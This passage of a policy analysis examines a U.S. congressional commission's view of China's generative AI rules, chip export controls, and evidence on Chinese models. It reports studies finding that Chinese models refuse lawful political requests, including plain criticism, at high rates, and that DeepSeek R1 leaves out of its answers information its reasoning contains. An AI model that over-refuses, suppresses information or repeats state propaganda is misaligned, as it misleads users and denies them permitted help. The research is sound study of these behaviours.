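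None of the 30 recommendations is about China's AI rules or the regulation of AI in the United States, and none mentions AI by name. The closest is number 9, in which the Commission asks Congress to consider restrictions on Chinese social media apps. Number 6 would create an American news service to counter Chinese propaganda abroad. The Commission also doesn't propose helping Chinese AI researchers stay in the United States, even though it counted their departure from China as an American advantage.

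### What became of the proposals

The single licensing system had evidently not come about by late 2025. In the key recommendations from its 2025 report, published online as *Recommendations*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission still complained of a "fragmented approach across multiple agencies" to export controls and sanctions. It wanted Congress to consider a new body that would combine the Commerce Department's export control bureau, the Treasury's sanctions office and parts of the State and Defense Departments. This proposal is more about enforcement than licensing, and the State Department office that licenses weapons exports is not among the offices the new body would have to include.

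There is less evidence about whether Congress acted on the other three recommendations. When the Commission discussed investment screening in 2025, the only law it mentioned as having strengthened CFIUS was from 2018. This suggests that Congress had not granted the wider powers, but a passing remark is weak evidence. The Commission had become more specific about Chinese electronics, asking for a ban on importing energy storage systems with remote monitoring. Its key recommendations for 2025 do not mention the risk matrix or the audit of the chip controls, but this doesn't show whether Congress acted on them.

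The Commission clearly thought companies could still get around the chip controls. It asked Congress to require tracking technology for controlled chips and to reward people who report violations. In 2023 it had treated iFlytek's rented chips as a loophole, but it now wanted Chinese customers to rent the most powerful chips still open to export through the cloud instead of buying them. Rental would become the only legal route to these chips, with identity checks and a duty to report suspicious use. The Commission presumably preferred rental because a cloud company can cut off a customer's access to a chip after the deal is made, which a seller cannot do.

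## How the assessment compares with other analyses and later evidence

### Three readings from 2023

In 2023, some outside observers saw China's generative AI rules mainly as a tool for controlling information, others as a burden that would slow Chinese companies, and others as light regulation meant to help them. The Commission's sentence on page 465 fits the first view because it attributes official interest in language models to the Party's fear of losing control.

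There is a good case for that reading. The Asia Society pointed out that public chatbots must go through a security review and an algorithm filing, while companies audit their own compliance with the ban on discrimination, with no compulsory outside check. The government required outside review where it saw the most danger, in what chatbots tell the public.

Sheehan also ranked information control first among the aims of Chinese AI regulation, but he found two other main goals, which were dealing with AI's effects on society and the economy and making China the world leader in the technology. For instance, the 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms protects delivery workers whose hours and pay depend on software, because academics and journalists had documented their conditions. Many provisions came from scholars and think tanks, and Sheehan saw no sign that Xi had dictated them. When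 CAC staff first met companies to discuss their algorithm filings, the staff reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and the companies had to use metaphors to explain them.

The Commission's sentence omits the second and third goals. The goal of leading the world in AI matters most in a report on competition, because it gave the regulators a reason to regulate less strictly.

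The view that the rules were a burden rested largely on the April draft. Sheehan's doubts about the accuracy standard concerned that draft, and a later note in the same paper calls the final version "significantly less restrictive". Writing in the Taipei Times in October 2023, Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, attributed the burden view to "popular perceptions" and argued that the rules would help Chinese AI companies, at least in the short term. The CAC had approved eight chatbots within two weeks, and large companies could easily afford to comply. Zhang also expected courts and regulators to be lenient with AI companies, as they had been with consumer internet companies in their early days. Competitors abroad faced more legal obstacles, as Italy had temporarily halted ChatGPT over privacy and American developers were fighting lawsuits over copyright and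 defamation. Zhang thought this leniency was unwise and warned that shielding big companies from accountability could eventually stifle innovation.

Zhang's argument applies better to Baidu than to a start-up, because it depends partly on "deep pockets". Nearly every public chatbot also needs a security assessment, although Zhang counted it as a relief that the requirement covers only services with influence over public opinion.

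The control and light-touch readings are compatible, because the government was strict about political speech and lenient about most other things. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, offer an explanation for the timing. They find that Chinese AI policy has cycled between control and growth as China's view of its own technological and economic position changed. In mid-2023 Chinese companies were trying to catch up with ChatGPT, which gave the government a good reason to soften the draft.

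### Political censorship in Chinese models

If the rules are mainly about information control, Chinese models should avoid political subjects that other models will discuss. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, tested this with 145 questions about Chinese politics compiled in June 2023. They took the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before blocking the whole edition in 2015.

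CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that in Pan and Xu's study of nine models, the Chinese models refused to answer 30 to 60 percent of the time and the Western ones at most 3 percent. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. The gap shrank on less sensitive questions, so Pan and Xu concluded that differences in technology and markets could not fully explain it.

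This is strong evidence of political censorship, but it doesn't show that the Interim Measures caused the censorship, because Chinese internet companies were censoring content long before 2023.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what triggers refusals. They gave ten models, including DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 Max, 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity. Some requests were only for help expressing an opinion, such as a statement criticizing a policy, while others were for help organizing people, for example around a petition. The researchers changed only the cities and the word for the government, so that the same request concerned Beijing, Washington or an invented town called Kingsport.

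The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request was about China. General caution about politics would not explain this difference, because it would have affected all three versions of the request alike. The Chinese models also refused requests to organize people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the aim was to support the government peacefully. The Interim Measures reflect the same concern by requiring a security assessment for services with "the capacity for social mobilization".

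Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors tolerated much criticism and concentrated on posts that could bring people together. The models were less selective and also refused some plain criticism. Liu and colleagues suggest that a company is better off refusing too much than drawing fine distinctions and risking a forbidden answer.

Liu and colleagues' other comparison was inconclusive. They matched 58 requests for help with things like rigging an election or staging a coup with 58 nonpolitical harmful requests of similar severity. Chinese models' refusal rate exceeded the other models' by 18.4 percentage points more on the political requests than on the nonpolitical ones. This could easily be due to chance, because about a quarter of the 70 ways to split the eight models into two groups of four give a difference at least as large. The difference also disappeared when the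 researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini. The result does not necessarily contradict Pan and Xu's findings, because they mostly asked models for information, while any cautious model may refuse to help plan a coup. Liu and colleagues do not claim that Chinese regulation caused the refusals they found.

Training data is another possible cause. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reported that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers closer to Beijing's positions in Chinese than in English. The CAC does not supervise the companies that make those models, but models are trained partly on Chinese state media. Some of the slant in Chinese models probably comes from training data too.

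Refusals are also an imperfect measure of censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested questions about political figures and found that models from Chinese companies refused more often when the figure was Chinese. But Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese than in other languages, DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often in Arabic, and in some "refusals" the model only said it did not know the person. Counting refusals misses propaganda too. In an example from *DeepSeek for healthcare*, DeepSeek was asked whether China's zero-COVID policy had violated civil liberties, and it answered at length, calling the policy "scientifically based and timely".

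### Censorship in downloadable models

Many Chinese companies publish the weights of their models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run a copy outside China. If the companies censored only through filters on their own websites, those copies would be uncensored. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* reported in February 2025 that this appeared to be the case.

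Later work contradicts that. *R1dacted* (2025) examined local copies of DeepSeek's R1 and assembled 10,030 prompts that triggered censorship. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training, censored its answers to only 1,344 of the same prompts, or 13.4 percent. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers had chosen the prompts for their effect on R1. Still, the same company made both models under the same rules, so a gap this wide suggests that the company's training choices affected censorship as well as the law.

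R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can compare the two. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) counted words related to the question in both texts for the 99 most frequently censored topics. In nearly all cases, the reasoning contained significantly more of these words than the answer. This may be partly because the reasoning is often longer, but the pattern suggests that the model left relevant information out of its answers. Liu and colleagues also found that open-weight models treated requests about China differently, though they could not separate the effect of the weights from that of filters around the model.

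In 2023 Sheehan predicted that China's rules would spread abroad as the default settings of Chinese technology, and mentioned content controls on language models in Indonesia. The evidence from R1 supports this. Although the Interim Measures do not apply abroad, a developer in Kenya who downloads a model trained to satisfy the CAC also gets the behavior that training produced. The Commission's 2023 warning about exported censorship now applies to language models as well as surveillance equipment.

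### Approvals and later rules

Hundreds of services followed the first eight, and by November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had completed the registration they need before launch, according to CEIAS. A regulator trying to hold the industry back would not have let so many through. But the count does not show how many companies gave up or waited for months, so it cannot establish that approval was easy.

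The test became more specific in February 2024, when China's cybersecurity standards committee published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document for companies preparing their security assessments. It calls for a list of at least 10,000 keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model should refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on a list of forbidden ones, and no more than 5 percent of those on another list, which covers subjects such as China's political system and history. A company therefore can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every political question, because the chatbot has to answer some of them acceptably.

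Separate rules on labelling took effect in September 2025. They require visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Sheehan had observed in 2023 that Chinese regulators tend to issue a new, targeted regulation whenever they find a gap in an old one, and the labelling rules follow that pattern.

On November 10, 2026, the USCC reported in its bulletin that China had proposed rules to restrict exports of its most advanced AI models. The Interim Measures instead govern what the Chinese public can see, including services from abroad. The proposal suggests that China does not consider these models second-rate, since governments do not usually restrict exports of technology they see that way.

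### How good Chinese models became

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (September 2026), Hedlin wrote that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, including Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Open-weight models generally trailed the best closed American ones, but the gap was narrowing. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

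A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) on November 20 found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy. Companies chose them because they were cheap, easy to customize and performed nearly as well as the best models.

These results are hard to reconcile with the prediction that the rules would cripple Chinese companies. Smaller companies also succeeded, which one might not have expected from Zhang's argument. Moonshot, the start-up behind Kimi, was among the companies that reportedly had to put their models through the CAC's review in 2024.

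The rules may still have slowed Chinese developers, but it is hard to say how much because American chip controls affected the same companies in the same years. A shortage of chips affects nearly everything a laboratory does, from training a model to serving its customers. Content rules mostly add work before and after launch, such as filtering data, testing answers and waiting for approval, and they exempt research that is not offered to the public as a service. If these rules were the main obstacle, Chinese models should be weakest on political topics. But the lag in the British estimate was in hacking skills, where political censorship should matter very little. A shortage of chips is a more likely cause of that lag, along with differences in money and talent.

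Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that government priorities and constraints on the industry have led Chinese developers to pursue other kinds of progress. This makes a single ranking of China and the United States less informative. The House Homeland Security Committee's report found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, strong Chinese models are weaker evidence that their makers overcame the chip controls or the content rules on their own.

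The finding is also relevant to the Commission's 2023 concern about American laboratories in China. If Chinese companies could train their own models on the answers of American models, they could learn from those models without relying on researchers in Microsoft's Beijing offices.

### The Commission's work on Chinese AI after 2023

None of the Commission's 2023 recommendations named AI, but the first recommendation in its 2024 report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" program to develop artificial general intelligence, which the Commission defined as systems that match or exceed human capabilities. SpaceNews reported that the Commission attributed China's progress in AI and other technologies to state-led investment and "techno-nationalist" strategies.

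The 2024 report's recommendation assumed a race to general intelligence. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers wanted to put AI to practical use rather than race to general intelligence. If Chan is right, the report misjudged what China was competing for.

The Commission then shifted its focus toward practical uses of AI. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report* describes its 2025 proposals on humanoid robots, industrial automation and unmanned systems, which the Commission called "the physical embodiment of artificial intelligence". The Commission wanted the Commerce Department to investigate whether China was dumping robots on foreign markets and to extend export controls to advanced autonomous technology.

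*Two Loops* (March 2026), a USCC working paper, departs further from the Commission's 2023 analysis, which treated access to advanced chips as one of the main American strengths. The paper argues that open models reduce the computing power needed to use AI, so Chinese manufacturers can adopt it widely and collect valuable data as they do. Even successful controls on training chips might therefore not stop China from gaining an advantage.

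In August 2026 the Commission published a paper on data. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026), in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷*, summarized the paper's argument that American AI companies had used nearly all the training text on the open internet, while China was systematically gathering data from businesses and the physical world that web crawlers cannot reach. This is a better argument than the one about surveillance in the 2023 report, because it addresses Allen's objection that data helps only if it resembles the task. Records from factory robots meet that condition when they are used to train other factory robots.

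Guancha called the Commission hawkish and accused it of hype, but did not dispute its evidence. The article is press commentary, not an official reply, but it does show how little contact the Commission had with the people it was writing about. Vice Chair Mike Kuiken had led a delegation to China in July, the Commission's first visit in seven years, and complained that many of the meetings it had requested never took place. Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology quoted by Guancha, said Beijing regards the Commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder. Speaking frankly with the commissioners would be risky for Chinese technology companies and bring them few benefits.

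The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on November 18, has one chapter on data and another on China's attempt to control AI technology "from Wafer to Weights". None of its ten chapter titles mentions censorship or Chinese AI regulation. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) reports that the Commission wants companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales will not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs. The Commission also considers Chinese open-weight models a possible risk to data and network security, and proposes independent security assessments and time-limited authorization for using them in critical infrastructure, national security and work with sensitive personal data.

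Like the Chinese rules, the proposal makes certain uses of AI depend on a security assessment. The Commission did not discuss that part of the Chinese rules in 2023. Its own version covers a short list of sensitive uses and does not regulate what a chatbot may tell the public about its government.
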